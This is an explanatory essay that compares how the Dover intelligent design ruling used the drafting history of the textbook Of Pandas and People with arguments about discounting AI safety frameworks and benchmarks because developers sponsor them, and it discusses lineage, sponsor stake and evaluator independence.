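# Should AI safety frameworks and benchmarks be discounted because of who sponsored them? The comparison with the Dover intelligent design ruling

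## The Dover ruling and the question it raises for AI standards

In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania stopped a school district from presenting intelligent design in biology lessons as an alternative to evolution. Part of the judge's reasoning concerned the origins of the idea, particularly the history of one textbook. Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) often concern origins too. AI companies write many of the safety policies, and run or pay for many of the tests, that outsiders use to judge their products, and some critics think this alone is a reason to trust the results less. Critics on the other side raise the same objection to advocacy groups that warn about AI. Whether the Dover case supports such arguments depends on how the judge used the textbook's history and how closely an AI test resembles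 a textbook.

### The school board and the lawsuit

On 18 October 2004 the elected school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, voted 6–3 to change the biology course to teach pupils about "gaps/problems in Darwin's theory" and about other theories "including, but not limited to, intelligent design". Board members did not discuss intelligent design at that meeting, and several who voted for the change admitted at trial that they had not understood it. The district's science teachers opposed the change.

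A month later the district announced that from January 2005 biology teachers would have to read a statement to their ninth-grade classes. Pupils would hear that the state required them to learn Darwin's theory, that the theory "is not a fact", and that intelligent design offers a different explanation of the origin of life. Interested pupils could consult a reference book, *Of Pandas and People*, of which the district had accepted sixty donated copies. The teachers refused, arguing in a memo to the board that their pupils would inevitably take intelligent design for a valid scientific theory. Administrators read the statement to the classes instead.

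Eleven parents had sued on 14 December 2004, arguing that the policy violated the Establishment Clause of the US Constitution's First Amendment, which forbids government to establish a religion. Judge John E. Jones III, whom President George W. Bush had nominated, heard the case without a jury between 26 September and 4 November 2005. The Pew Research Center's *District Court Contends that Dover, Pa., Challenge to Teaching Evolution*, a summary from the day of the judgment, describes the case as the first court test of intelligent design.

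On 20 December Jones ruled for the parents and permanently barred the policy. Near the end of his 139-page opinion he wrote that intelligent design is not science and that "ID cannot uncouple itself from its creationist, and thus religious, antecedents". These findings are separate, because the first depends on what intelligent design asserts and whether anyone could test it, while the second depends on its history.

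The ruling is binding only in the Middle District of Pennsylvania (Education Week, 2005), though legal observers expected other courts and school boards to take notice. No higher court reviewed it. In November, voters had replaced most of the board members who backed the policy, and the new board had little reason to appeal.

### Why creationists changed their vocabulary

Creationism here means the belief that a supernatural creator made the various kinds of living things, and that they did not evolve from common ancestors. Intelligent design is the argument that life is too complex to have arisen by unguided evolution alone, so an intelligence must have designed it. Its official position leaves the designer unnamed. John Haught, a theologian who testified for the parents, traced the reasoning back to Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century: complex design requires a designer, nature is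 complex, therefore nature had a designer. The clergyman William Paley made much the same case early in the nineteenth century. Two of the school board's expert witnesses, Michael Behe and Scott Minnich, conceded that their argument was Paley's, and both said they personally believed the designer was God.

The silence about God has a legal background. In 1968 the US Supreme Court struck down an Arkansas ban on teaching evolution. Opponents of evolution then promoted laws that gave the biblical account equal time. After courts rejected those laws, the opponents promoted others that required "creation science", which presented the same account in scientific language. Louisiana's version forbade public schools to teach evolution unless they also taught creation science.

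In *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Louisiana law. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, looked past the law's stated aim of protecting academic freedom to what its backers had said while promoting it. The sponsor, Senator Bill Keith, had told a hearing that he would prefer schools to teach neither creationism nor evolution. His leading expert had testified that creation science included belief in a supernatural creator. Brennan concluded that the legislature's main purpose was to advance a religious doctrine, which the Establishment Clause prohibits.

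The 7–2 decision stopped states from requiring creation science but did not outlaw all teaching of it, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia points out. Brennan wrote that schools might validly teach "a variety of scientific theories about the origins of humankind" if they did so with a clear secular intent. This gave anyone who wanted creationist ideas in the classroom a strong incentive to find a version that could pass for one of those theories, and the obvious first step was to remove the religious words.

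Some creationists did just that, according to NCSE's *Edwards v. Aguillard*, a short account by the National Center for Science Education, and the result re-emerged in the 1990s as part of the intelligent design movement. NCSE defends the teaching of evolution and advised the Dover parents, so it had a side in the dispute, but its account also has documentary support. Forrest (2005), in *Supplement to Expert Witness Report*, examined drafts of *Of Pandas and People* that came out in the litigation and concluded that the book's terminology changed after the *Edwards* ruling while its creationist content hardly changed.

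### Benchmarks, evaluations and safety frameworks

Most of the AI documents in dispute differ in kind from a school textbook. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI models. One might consist of a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers, scored by the share a model gets right. Evaluation is a broader term for any systematic assessment, before or after release, of what a system can do, where it is vulnerable or what effects it may have. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear.

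The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, defines AI safety frameworks as typically consisting of if-then commitments, in which a developer applies stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated threshold. Several developers have released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Developers need evaluations to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, and those evaluations may rely heavily on benchmarks. The same company can therefore write the rule, choose the test, run it and announce the result.

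A developer usually has a financial stake in its test results, but which result it prefers depends on the test. A high score in coding or mathematics attracts customers, while a finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold can bring delay and the cost of safeguards. The complaint that a company "has an interest" is therefore of little use unless the critic identifies which result the company would prefer.

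Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe how far this control extends. Developers hold the data, logs and model access that serious testing requires, so they largely decide what testers examine, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret it. Outside evaluators typically come in because a company has invited or hired them. People who test without an invitation may lose access to the model or face legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

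The usual terms for these arrangements come from auditing. The developer runs a first-party evaluation on its own model, a contractor it hires runs a second-party evaluation, and somebody outside runs a third-party evaluation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours third-party work partly because third-party evaluators have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. The boundary is less clear in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) mentions in a footnote that many experts on the most advanced systems own shares in the companies that build them. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their laboratories with employee-like access. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing the findings soon followed.

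Other parties besides developers also have something to gain. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "ideological capture" of evaluators as well as capture by industry, and an advocacy group that raises money by warning of a danger has its own preferred result. The warning also applies to Kalkar and colleagues, who work for bodies such as the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation. They want independent evaluators to examine a much wider range of AI systems than current proposals cover, which would mean more work for organisations like theirs. Their description of who controls testing may well be right, but anyone who discounts a developer's claims because of its interests should be ready to question theirs for the same reason.

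### Lineage and stake

The history of *Of Pandas and People* and the finances of an AI company are both facts about provenance, meaning where a document, test or claim came from, including who wrote it, who paid for it and what earlier text it descends from. AI researchers use "data provenance" for a record of where data comes from and how people have processed it, and this report uses the term more broadly. Provenance has two parts, which support quite different conclusions. One is lineage, or descent from earlier texts, which a reader can show by comparing versions. The other is stake, or what a sponsor gains or loses by the result.

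Jones based his finding about the textbook mainly on the book's history. He wrote for the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania that the "history and historical pedigree" of *Of Pandas and People* was probably the strongest evidence that intelligent design is creationist in nature. The school board asked him to ignore this evidence because its members had known nothing of the drafts and did not know the publisher's president. Jones refused because the evidence showed what intelligent design was, regardless of what the board knew.

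The book's publisher, the Foundation for Thought and Ethics, had a financial stake in Dover too. It tried to join the case in May 2005, and its lawyers at the Alliance Defense Fund (2005) argued that a victory for the parents would damage its ability to sell textbooks. According to NCSE, the foundation put its possible losses at about half a million dollars. Jones turned the request down in July, and his finding about the book would stand even if the foundation had had no money at stake.

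William Buckingham, who chaired the board's curriculum committee, had collected $850 at his church for the sixty donated copies, and the father of board president Alan Bonsell had bought them. Buckingham and Bonsell both concealed this when lawyers questioned them under oath. Jones treated the concealment as evidence of what the two men were trying to achieve, but he relied on the book itself to determine what it contained.

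Most complaints about AI standards concern the sponsor's stake in the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and that this came out only on the day OpenAI announced a score. People who object to this funding mean that OpenAI stood to benefit, not that the problems descend from an older, discredited set.

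A sponsor's stake in a result supports a weaker inference than lineage did in Dover. If two texts share a definition and differ only in a label, whatever is true of the older text's content is also true of the newer one's, and the Supreme Court had already ruled on the older content by the time of Dover. A stake gives a reason to suspect that a result leans in a certain direction, but it comes with no earlier ruling to apply, and a company that profits from a high score may still have earned it. To decide how much to distrust the result, readers also need to know how much freedom the sponsor had to shape it and how likely outsiders were to notice.

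AI documents do go through successive versions. When a developer revises its safety framework, it can rename the old commitments without changing their substance, or change what they require under the same names. Readers could tell which it had done by comparing versions, without knowing what the company stood to gain.

### Three questions inside the word "discount"

Discounting a result means believing it less than if someone with no stake in it had reported it. In arguments about AI, people often use the word more broadly and combine questions that have different answers. Suppose a developer cites a test it designed and ran itself when announcing that its new model cannot give useful help to someone making a biological weapon.

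Whether the claim is true depends on the model, and who paid for the test has no effect on what the model can do. A critic who treats the developer's interest as proof that the model is dangerous commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by its origin alone.

The sponsor does matter when readers decide how far to believe a developer's report that its model is safe. If the developer would quite probably have published the same report about a dangerous model, the report is weak evidence of safety, even if it happens to be correct. If outsiders can rerun the test, they need to rely much less on the developer's word.

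A regulator deciding whether to adopt a test as a standard has to consider not only its accuracy but also who can change it later, who can inspect it, and whether it measures what matters under the law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk, so even a sound benchmark from an honest sponsor may make a poor legal threshold. A regulator may also accept a company's own test temporarily because no better one exists.

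American states are already making such choices. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring large AI developers to undergo annual third-party audits from 2028. In September 2026, California set up a scheme to approve independent verifiers, but it doesn't require developers to use one. Neither legislature had to find that a particular company's results were false.

In Dover, Jones answered a question of this last kind. His order governs what a public school may require its teachers to present in science class. He wrote that he did not dispute that intelligent design should continue to be "studied, debated, and discussed".

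## How the court traced the textbook's origins

The parents' lawyers could compare *Of Pandas and People* with its earlier versions because the publisher had kept them. The first clue was a 1981 advertisement in a creationist newspaper. In it, the Foundation for Thought and Ethics sought authors for a textbook presenting "both evolution and creation", as Barbara Forrest recalls in NCSE's *My Role in Kitzmiller v Dover* (2006). Material in NCSE's archives also led Nick Matzke, then on its staff, to suspect that a 1987 manuscript, *Biology and Origins*, used "creation" where the published book had "intelligent design".

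In April 2005 the lawyers subpoenaed the foundation and its president, Jon Buell. They demanded *Biology and Origins* and any other documents relating to the book's publication, according to NCSE's *Subpoena to FTE for Drafts of "Of Pandas and People"*. The foundation asked a federal court in Texas to cancel the subpoena and lost. It then handed over thousands of pages, including five drafts of the book.

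### The drafts in order

Forrest, a philosopher at Southeastern Louisiana University who testified for the parents, arranged the drafts by date. The earliest was *Creation Biology* (1983), followed by *Biology and Creation* (1986) and *Biology and Origins* (1987). Two manuscripts titled *Of Pandas and People* also date from 1987, one in creationist language and the other in the language of intelligent design. The foundation published the book in 1989 and a second edition, the one Dover's pupils could consult, in 1993.

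Dean Kenyon and Percival Davis wrote the book. In 1986, while working on *Biology and Creation*, Kenyon gave a sworn statement in the Louisiana lawsuit that the Supreme Court later decided as *Edwards v. Aguillard*. Forrest points out that Kenyon defended creation science there as the only alternative to evolution, so he, at least, had good reason to follow the outcome.

Before comparing vocabulary, Forrest had to show that the later manuscripts were revisions of the 1983 text, not new books on the same theme. The 1983 draft and the 1993 edition both have six chapters, on much the same subjects. Wesley Elsberry of NCSE also wrote a program that compared the 1993 text with each draft. It listed passages of ten words or more if at least six words occurred in both texts, and it accepted near matches between words. One such passage accuses biologists of classifying organisms by their assumed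 evolutionary relationships and then citing the classification as evidence for those relationships. The two versions are identical except for the ending, which is "The reasoning is circular!" in 1983 and "The reasoning is circular, the confidence misplaced" in 1993. Two people writing independently would be unlikely to produce many matches like this.

When Forrest testified on 5 October 2005, she showed the court two charts of word counts from drafts of *Pandas*. The charts appear in *I guess ID really was "Creationism's Trojan Horse" after all*, a post on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolution. For one chart, she counted the strings "creation" and "design" in every draft. Both strings can appear in sentences unrelated to the dispute, so for the other she counted "creationis", which matches both "creationism" and "creationist", and the full phrase "intelligent design". This narrower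 search showed an even sharper change. The creationist terms dominate through the first 1987 manuscript, and the design terms dominate in the next one.

A single sentence illustrates the switch. The authors have just described two rival views, and they report that evolutionists think "the former" is correct. Roberts (2005), in *Re*, a message to an email list, quotes what comes next in each manuscript:

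| Manuscript | Page | Rest of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| *Creation Biology* (1983) | 3-34 | "creationists … conclude the latter is correct" |
| *Biology and Creation* (1986) | 3-33 | "creationists accept the latter view" |
| *Biology and Origins* (1987) | 3-38 | "creationists accept the latter view" |
| *Of Pandas and People* (1987, creationist version) | 3-40 | "creationists accept the latter view" |
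| *Of Pandas and People* (1987, intelligent design version) | 3-41 | "cdesign proponentsists accept the latter view" |

The last entry looks like a botched attempt to replace "creationists" with "design proponents" that left the "c" at one end and the "ists" at the other. The Panda's Thumb's *Missing link* (2005) publicised the slip in November, about a month after Forrest's testimony. The slip is the most famous piece of evidence from the case, but it proves only that somebody produced this passage by editing the creationist version. It doesn't show why they did so or whether the rest of the book changed too.

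### What the judge concluded from the drafts

Jones (2005), in *Kitzmiller et al. v Dover Area School District et al*, found from the comparison that the early drafts defined creation science exactly as the later ones defined intelligent design. He also found that the publisher had systematically replaced about 150 instances of words related to "creation", such as "creationism" and "creationist", shortly after the Supreme Court's decision in *Edwards*.

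The drafts' definition of creation matters most. From 1986, they defined it as the view that living things "began abruptly through the agency of an intelligent creator" and were complete from the start, so that the first fish, for example, already had fins and scales. The second 1987 manuscript and both published editions define intelligent design the same way, except that life now began "through an intelligent agency". It is therefore very hard to argue that the authors had replaced one theory with another.

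Jones's word "identical" is slightly too strong, and Forrest more carefully called the definitions "almost identical". The 1993 edition still traced life to a "master intellect", a phrase the authors had used since 1986, when they called that intellect "the creator of life". Two of the school board's own experts, Scott Minnich and Steven Fuller, also described the definition as special creation, the idea that a creator made each kind of animal separately. This evidence weakens a possible defence of the book, that the difference between the definitions is crucial since an intelligent agency need not be God.

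The number of replacements rules out a stray edit but would prove little on its own, because publishers often update a term throughout a book without trying to conceal anything.

The date makes a gradual drift in vocabulary unlikely. The Supreme Court decided *Edwards* on 19 June 1987, and NCSE reports that the second manuscript from that year has a new footnote citing the decision. Whoever revised the text therefore knew about it. But the date alone is compatible with proper behaviour, since a publisher that learned it could no longer sell creationism to public schools might have taken the creationism out.

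An attempt to avoid the effect of *Edwards* explains the new words, the unchanged definition and the timing. Of the innocent explanations, a change of theory would explain the new words but not the old definition, and a change of house style would explain both but leave the timing as a coincidence. Jones concluded that the publisher had deliberately changed the words "without any corresponding change in content".

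### The explanations Jones rejected

The foundation argued that by leaving out "creation" and "creationism" it had expressly rejected creationism. Jones answered that the unchanged content directly refuted this.

Buell had offered a different account when lawyers questioned him before the trial, calling "creation" a mere "placeholder" in the first version of *Biology and Origins*. The drafts don't fit that description, because Forrest found that they already used "creation" and "intelligent design" side by side as synonyms. The 1983 draft, for instance, describes water as something creationists regard as a major example of intelligent design. A reviewer of that draft had even suggested in the margin that the authors "weave into" a paragraph the word "creationist", so that readers would know which explanation they were supposed to prefer. That suggestion would make little sense if the word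 was going to be removed.

Michael Behe, the board's lead expert, tried to separate the definition from creationism by reading it as a description of the fossil record, in which new forms of life seem to appear suddenly. Jones called this illogical. He wrote that the passage is a conclusion about how life began, which the authors reached by interpreting the fossils. The wording supports Jones, because describing fossils would not require mentioning an intelligent agency. *Biology and Origins* also distinguishes the hypothesis from the fossil record, claiming that the "creation hypothesis" agrees with a face-value reading of the fossils.

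The board's remaining argument was that "creationism" should refer only to arguments based on Genesis, a young earth and a worldwide flood. Jones found that this is only one form of creationism, and the drafts support his finding because they describe the young-earth view as one creationist position among several.

Glenn Morton found it disturbing that lawyers could use an author's discarded drafts to overrule the text the author chose to publish. Roberts replied that scholars do this all the time, including with successive versions of Darwin's work. Morton's worry is reasonable where the author has changed the substance, but here the definition that counted against the book was also in the published edition.

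### The publisher's filings and the Wedge Document

Jones also considered papers about the people and organisations behind intelligent design. He was applying the endorsement test, under which a judge decides whether an informed observer would see a government act as favouring a religion. Courts presume that this observer knows the policy's history and social setting, so Jones had reason to look beyond the textbook.

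The foundation's articles of incorporation and tax filings describe it as a religious, Christian organisation. Its 2003 tax return gave its primary purpose as "Promoting & Publishing Textbooks Presenting a Christian Perspective". In a 2002 fundraising letter, Buell assured a potential donor that God "is working through FTE". These documents help to explain why the foundation would want creationist ideas in biology lessons, but a Christian publisher can produce a sound chemistry textbook. Without the drafts, the documents would have been grounds only for suspicion about *Pandas*.

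The Wedge Document is a strategy paper from the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank that leads the promotion of intelligent design. Its stated goals include defeating "scientific materialism and its destructive moral, cultural, and political legacies" and replacing science as currently practised with "theistic and Christian science". Jones called the document dramatic evidence that the movement's aims were religious.

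The Discovery Institute paper tells us little about how Kenyon and Davis wrote their book. Matzke notes in *The "Pandas" Drafts* that the institute did not set up the centre that produced the paper until 1996. The second edition of *Pandas* had come out three years earlier. The paper is good evidence of what the leading organisation hoped to achieve with intelligent design by the late 1990s, but the drafts are much better evidence of what the term meant when it first appeared in the textbook.

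### A procedure for other documents

The work on *Pandas* can be divided into six steps. Anyone could apply them to a document that exists in several versions, including an AI company's safety framework.

1. Collect every version, unpublished drafts included. Without the second 1987 manuscript, Forrest would have had to jump from a creationist draft straight to the published book of 1989, and it would have been harder to connect the change with *Edwards*.
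2. Align the passages that correspond, to establish that one text descends from the other. Software helps but doesn't replace reading. Elsberry's program could not pick up "master intellect" as a match in its own right, because it looked for runs of at least ten words.
3. Count the old and new terms in each version. Start with a broad search and then narrow it to remove irrelevant uses.
4. Compare the definitions word by word, noting differences as small as "creator" and "agency". This step shows whether the content changed along with the name.
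5. Date the change, preferably from something inside the document such as the *Edwards* footnote, and see whether an outside event had just given the sponsor a reason to make it.
6. Test the innocent explanations. Work out what the drafts would look like if each one were true, as Forrest did with Buell's placeholder, and check.

The comparison can also clear a sponsor of relabelling. The best evidence would be a new definition that excludes things the old one covered, or the removal of arguments that depended on the old idea. The outside event could not have prompted new wording that appeared well before it. It would also help the sponsor if others already used the new term for something different.

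*Pandas* has a few features of this kind. Its authors were using the phrase "intelligent design" in 1983, four years before *Edwards*, so they didn't invent it in response to the ruling. By 1993 they had cut a long discussion of young-earth creationism to a brief mention and dropped an appeal to "special creation" that was still in the 1989 edition. These were real revisions, but none changed the central definition, and the 1993 edition still includes the young-earth view as one that some "design proponents" hold.

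Forrest and NCSE wanted the parents to win, which is a reason to check their selection of quotations. It is little reason to doubt the result, because the foundation itself supplied the drafts and the board's lawyers could have produced passages that supported their side. Jones noted that Behe and Minnich relied mainly on assertion when they denied that intelligent design is creationism, and did not directly rebut the book's history.

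### A family tree of anti-evolution bills

Matzke later applied a statistical version of the tracing method to legislation. After the Dover ruling, opponents of evolution mostly stopped proposing that schools teach intelligent design and instead promoted bills encouraging "critical analysis" of evolution. Matzke, by then an evolutionary biologist, suspected that legislators were copying these bills from one another. *Science* published his study online in December 2015.

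Matzke's sample consisted of 65 bills from 2004 onwards, a model bill from the Discovery Institute and a school board policy from Ouachita Parish, Louisiana, according to Pacific Standard's *The Evolution of Anti-Evolution Laws*, but NCSE's *Matzke's Kitzmas tree!* gives a total of 75 bills and policies. The texts came from an NCSE database.

Biologists reconstruct family trees, or phylogenies, by recording which traits species share and inferring how they descended from common ancestors. Matzke used words and phrases as the traits. He lined up the bills, recorded which wording each one contained and ran the results through software that biologists use on DNA, fossils and viruses. Australian National University's *How anti-evolution bills evolve* mentions that researchers had already applied such software to manuscripts of Chaucer and the Bible.

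He first tested whether the bills had a common ancestry, since legislators might have written similar bills independently. He put the signal of common ancestry at about 12 sigma in an interview with Mirsky (2015), *Evolution Still on Trial 10 Years after Dover*. Sigma measures how far a result lies from what chance would produce, and physicists usually look for five.

Matzke then estimated when the copying happened and which bill came from which. Researchers could use older methods to show that two texts were related, but with newer ones they can also estimate the probability that one is the direct ancestor of the other. Matzke found about six pairs where that probability was above 90 per cent. For one pair, he calculated a 93 per cent chance that a 2005 Alabama bill came from a particular 2004 Alabama bill. In *Discovery Institute* (The Panda's Thumb, 2015), he explained that the bills suited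 the method because they have many traits to compare, while fossil clams have few and are much harder to place. Very short policy documents would also have too few traits to place easily.

The tree starts with bills proposed in Alabama in 2004 and 2005 and has two main branches. Bills on the older branch, usually called academic freedom acts, concentrated on evolution. The newer branch, the science education acts, began in 2006, when the Ouachita Parish board adopted a policy that added global warming and human cloning to the topics for critical analysis. According to a press report quoted in Freethought Blogs' *Taking a phylogenetic approach to the law* (2015), 32 later bills adopted this change. Louisiana passed one of them in 2008, and Tennessee passed another in 2012.

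The Louisiana bill also shows a limit of the tree image. A standard family tree gives each branch only one parent, but this bill has two because its sponsors combined wording from the Ouachita policy and the Alabama bills.

Matzke's evidence that legislators copied from one another is strong, but his further conclusion that the bills are all "stealth creationism" needs evidence from outside the tree. Most of the bills avoid mentioning creationism. According to *The Evolution of Antievolution Policies* (2015), a release from NIMBioS, the institute where he began the work, he connected most of them to creationism through statements in the legislation or by the sponsors. For the rest, he relied on their being close copies of religiously motivated bills, as he told a reporter quoted in NCSE's *Matzke's Kitzmas tree in the news*.

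That last inference is weaker than the one Jones drew about *Pandas*. State legislators borrow from one another's bills on many subjects, and someone can copy a text without sharing the motives of whoever first proposed it. There is also much less to compare. Forrest could set the definition of creation in *Pandas* beside a definition of intelligent design, but a bill that merely encourages critical analysis contains no positive theory. Matzke acknowledged the difficulty to Mirsky, saying that the older policies at least made clear what their supporters wanted schools to teach.

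## What the textbook's origins proved, and what they did not

The drafts could affect the outcome only because judges then had to consider why a school adopted a policy and how people would understand it. Jones applied two legal tests, and the textbook's history mattered much more under one than the other.

### How history entered the legal tests

The Lemon test is named after *Lemon v. Kurtzman*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Establishment Clause Limits on Government Support for Religion* (2025), the test required a law to have a secular purpose, to have a main effect that neither advanced nor inhibited religion, and to avoid entangling government excessively with religion. The endorsement test, with its informed observer, grew out of the requirement about effect.

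Jones ruled against the school board because of the policy's purpose, its effect and its endorsement of religion. The evidence about purpose came mainly from the board members, including their religious remarks at public meetings. The textbook's drafts could add little to this evidence because the board had never seen them. Gillen (2009), in *Intelligent Design and the Constitution*, calls the purpose finding the most case-specific part of the ruling and the least important for the wider debate. Gillen defended the board at the trial, but he is right, since another board could adopt the same policy for better reasons.

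To decide whether the policy endorsed religion, Jones considered how it would look to a student and to an informed adult in Dover. In the section *Application of the Endorsement Test to the ID Policy*, he presumed the adult would know that intelligent design had developed from earlier forms of creationism. Such an adult would recognise "theory, not fact" as a slogan creationists had used before, and would notice that the board gave pupils no similar warning about any other scientific theory.

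Jones also had some evidence of how real residents saw the policy. The parents' lawyers collected 225 letters and 62 editorials from the two local newspapers, and 146 of the letters and 45 of the editorials discussed the dispute in religious terms. People who write to newspapers are not a random sample of a town, and a writer can bring up religion to deny that it is involved. But the board had raised the subject itself in February 2005, when it sent every household a newsletter whose list of common questions included "Isn't ID simply religion in disguise?"

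The informed adult in the endorsement test knows things that no resident could have known when the board voted. The parents' lawyers did not demand the drafts until April 2005, six months later, so the imagined observer has the knowledge of a judge at the end of a six-week trial. Gillen dismisses the test as "utterly subjective". That is too harsh about the history, which Jones could document, but fair about the last step, where a judge has to decide how the observer would react.

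### Why Jones found that intelligent design is not science

Jones had already found an endorsement of religion when he turned to whether intelligent design is science. He still called the answer essential to his holding, and he hoped it would spare other courts a second long trial. He concluded that intelligent design is not science for three reasons, any one of which he considered sufficient.

One reason the court gave for ruling that intelligent design is not science was that it relies on supernatural causes. Scientists look for natural explanations that other people can test, a convention philosophers call methodological naturalism. Behe, testifying for the board, wanted a broader definition of science that would include intelligent design, and he admitted that his definition would also include astrology.

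Jones also found that the theory rested on a false choice. Defenders of creation science had treated every problem for evolution as support for creation, and he saw the same mistake in Behe's argument from irreducible complexity. Behe claims that some biological systems stop working if any part is missing, so natural selection could not have built them gradually. Jones reasoned that if Behe were right about some system, that would count against evolution but would not show that anybody had designed it. The board's own expert, Scott Minnich, conceded that irreducible complexity tests evolution and not design.

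The remaining reason was that scientists had refuted the attacks on evolution. Behe had applied his argument to three systems:

- The bacterial flagellum is a tail that works as a rotary motor. Researchers had identified a possible precursor, a smaller set of parts that does a different job on its own.
- Whales and dolphins lack one part of the blood-clotting sequence and puffer fish lack three, yet their blood clots.
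- Behe had written that a natural explanation of the immune system's origin was impossible. When the parents' lawyers showed him fifty-eight peer-reviewed publications on the subject, he replied that they were not "good enough".

None of this depends on the drafts. Puffer fish would still lack three parts of the clotting sequence if the drafts had been destroyed. Jones did cite the Wedge Document to show that the movement wanted to admit supernatural explanations into science, but Minnich and Fuller had acknowledged this when they testified for the board.

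The findings about science could not have decided the case alone, because the Constitution does not forbid schools to teach bad science. Gouzoules (2026) points out in *Teaching Evolution After Kennedy and Mahmoud* that if a school taught alchemy or a flat earth, its opponents would have to fight it through politics. The Dover parents had to show that the policy promoted religion. They had other evidence for that, such as the theory's need for a supernatural designer, but the drafts tied the book directly to a doctrine the Supreme Court had already found to be religious.

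### Objections to the findings about science

The philosopher Evan Fales thinks Jones reached the right result by bad arguments. In Internet Infidels' *Animadversions on Kitzmiller v. Dover* (2009), he denies that supernatural claims are always untestable. The claim that God created the universe 6,000 years ago is supernatural, and scientists have tested it. Many natural claims are impossible to test, such as Fales's example that a cosmic ray caused a mutation in a particular bacterium a billion years ago. Replacing the cosmic ray with God makes the claim supernatural but no harder to test.

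Fales also disputes Jones's point about the false choice. Suppose three theories cover all the possibilities, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If new evidence reduces the first to 40 per cent, the other two together must rise from 40 to 60. All of the gain might go to one of them, so a supporter of the other cannot assume that their theory has become more likely. Jones was therefore right that evidence against evolution is not automatically evidence for design, but it could be, and Fales argues that Jones never showed otherwise.

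Koperski (2008), in *Two Bad Ways to Attack Intelligent Design and Two Good Ones*, objects to methodological naturalism on historical grounds. In 1870 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell argued, in an encyclopaedia article on atoms rather than a work of theology, that atoms are so uniform that they must "have been made". Scientists have also given up rules that once seemed fundamental. Most physicists stopped insisting that every event has a cause after quantum mechanics made this hard to maintain. Koperski concludes that nobody can rule out design by definition.

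Neither philosopher thinks intelligent design is good science. Fales complains that its supporters refuse to say who the designer is or how and when the designer acted, so the theory cannot predict anything new. Koperski wants results rather than promises, and thinks the theory is more radical than biology's unsolved problems require.

Their objections leave the biological evidence as the strongest part of Jones's case, but that evidence supports a slightly different conclusion. If researchers tested Behe's claims about blood clotting and found them wrong, the claims look like failed science rather than something outside science. Jones tried to avoid this difficulty by separating the two halves of the theory, accepting that people can test its attack on evolution but not its claim that a designer was responsible.

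### The charge of genetic fallacy

Before the trial began, William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who helped lead the intelligent design movement, objected to arguments from origins. In *Rebuttal to Reports by Opposing Expert Witnesses*, Dembski (2005) accused Barbara Forrest of the genetic fallacy, quoting a logic textbook: "how an idea originated is irrelevant to its viability". Forrest had mentioned that one of the Discovery Institute's main donors once supported a group that advocates Christian reconstructionism. Dembski replied that the Playboy Foundation had given Eugenie Scott of NCSE an award named after Hugh Hefner, and that this was no reason to reject NCSE's work.

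Dembski wanted critics to separate the theory from its supporters' motives and from any religious conclusions people draw from it. That is a sound rule, but he broke it when he wrote that Forrest's opposition to intelligent design "follows as a matter of course" from her secular humanism.

Forrest had quoted religious statements that people in the movement made between about 1980 and 1996. Dembski also asked whether intelligent design had developed since then or had "merely changed its terminology". The drafts answer that question for *Pandas*, where they show a change of terminology. They are much weaker evidence about Behe's *Darwin's Black Box* (1996) and Dembski's *The Design Inference* (1998), which came out after the textbook's second edition. Behe disagrees with the textbook's definition of intelligent design and, as Koperski points out, accepts that species share common ancestors.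 Jones could treat *Pandas* as representative because the board presented it that way, but parents suing a board that used other books would need other evidence.

Francis Beckwith, then a professor of church-state studies at Baylor University, turned the objection into a legal argument. In a February 2006 talk reported by Baptist Press (2006), he called it "logically fallacious and constitutionally suspect" to strike down a policy solely because its supporters have religious motives. People can support the same law for different reasons. In the 1800s, for example, Baptists in Danbury, Connecticut, objected to a tax that helped the Congregationalist church. They may have objected because they believed coerced faith is not genuine, but a secular citizen could have opposed the same tax. Beckwith feared that judges who examine motives would drive religious citizens out of politics.

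The logical half of this complaint does not apply to Jones's reasoning. He examined the board members' motives because the Lemon test required him to determine what the board was trying to achieve. He did not infer that intelligent design is false because its supporters are Christians, which would have been a fallacy. Beckwith's constitutional worry is harder to answer, because under a purpose test two boards could adopt identical policies and only one would have broken the law.

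Koperski accepts, for the sake of argument, everything Forrest alleged about the movement's religious aims, and then asks, "So what?" He recalls a Marxist professor who became an academic to promote socialism. Koperski thinks a journal editor judging that professor's papers should have ignored that motive, and that critics should likewise judge Behe's arguments without regard to motive.

Pynes (2012), in *Ad Hominem Arguments and Intelligent Design*, replied that criticism of the person is sometimes relevant. A jury should be wary of a prisoner who gets a shorter sentence for testifying, and a shopper should be wary of a salesperson on commission who says a dress looks great. Pynes compared supporters of intelligent design to the salesperson, because many Christians believe God has commanded them to spread the faith.

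One of Pynes's own examples weakens his argument. He considers it unfair to dismiss Amnesty International's view of trade with China because of its motives, since the organisation is trying to help other people rather than make a profit, but evangelists also believe they are helping other people.

Koperski answered that the prisoner and the salesperson ask others to take their word. Behe argues from published research on the flagellum and blood clotting, so his critics can examine it and his reasoning for themselves. Isaac Newton hoped his *Principia* would encourage belief in God, but that is no reason to reject his physics.

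Koperski has the better argument when specialists debate one another, but it fits a school less well. A ninth-grader who reads *Pandas* is unlikely to look up research on puffer fish, so has to trust the authors to describe it fairly, which makes the authors more like Pynes's salesperson. Kevin Padian, the only witness with expertise in palaeontology, testified that the book misrepresented the fossil evidence on several subjects, including the origin of birds and whales. The authors' motives gave people a reason to check the book, but someone still had to compare it with the evidence, as Padian did, to find out whether it was accurate.

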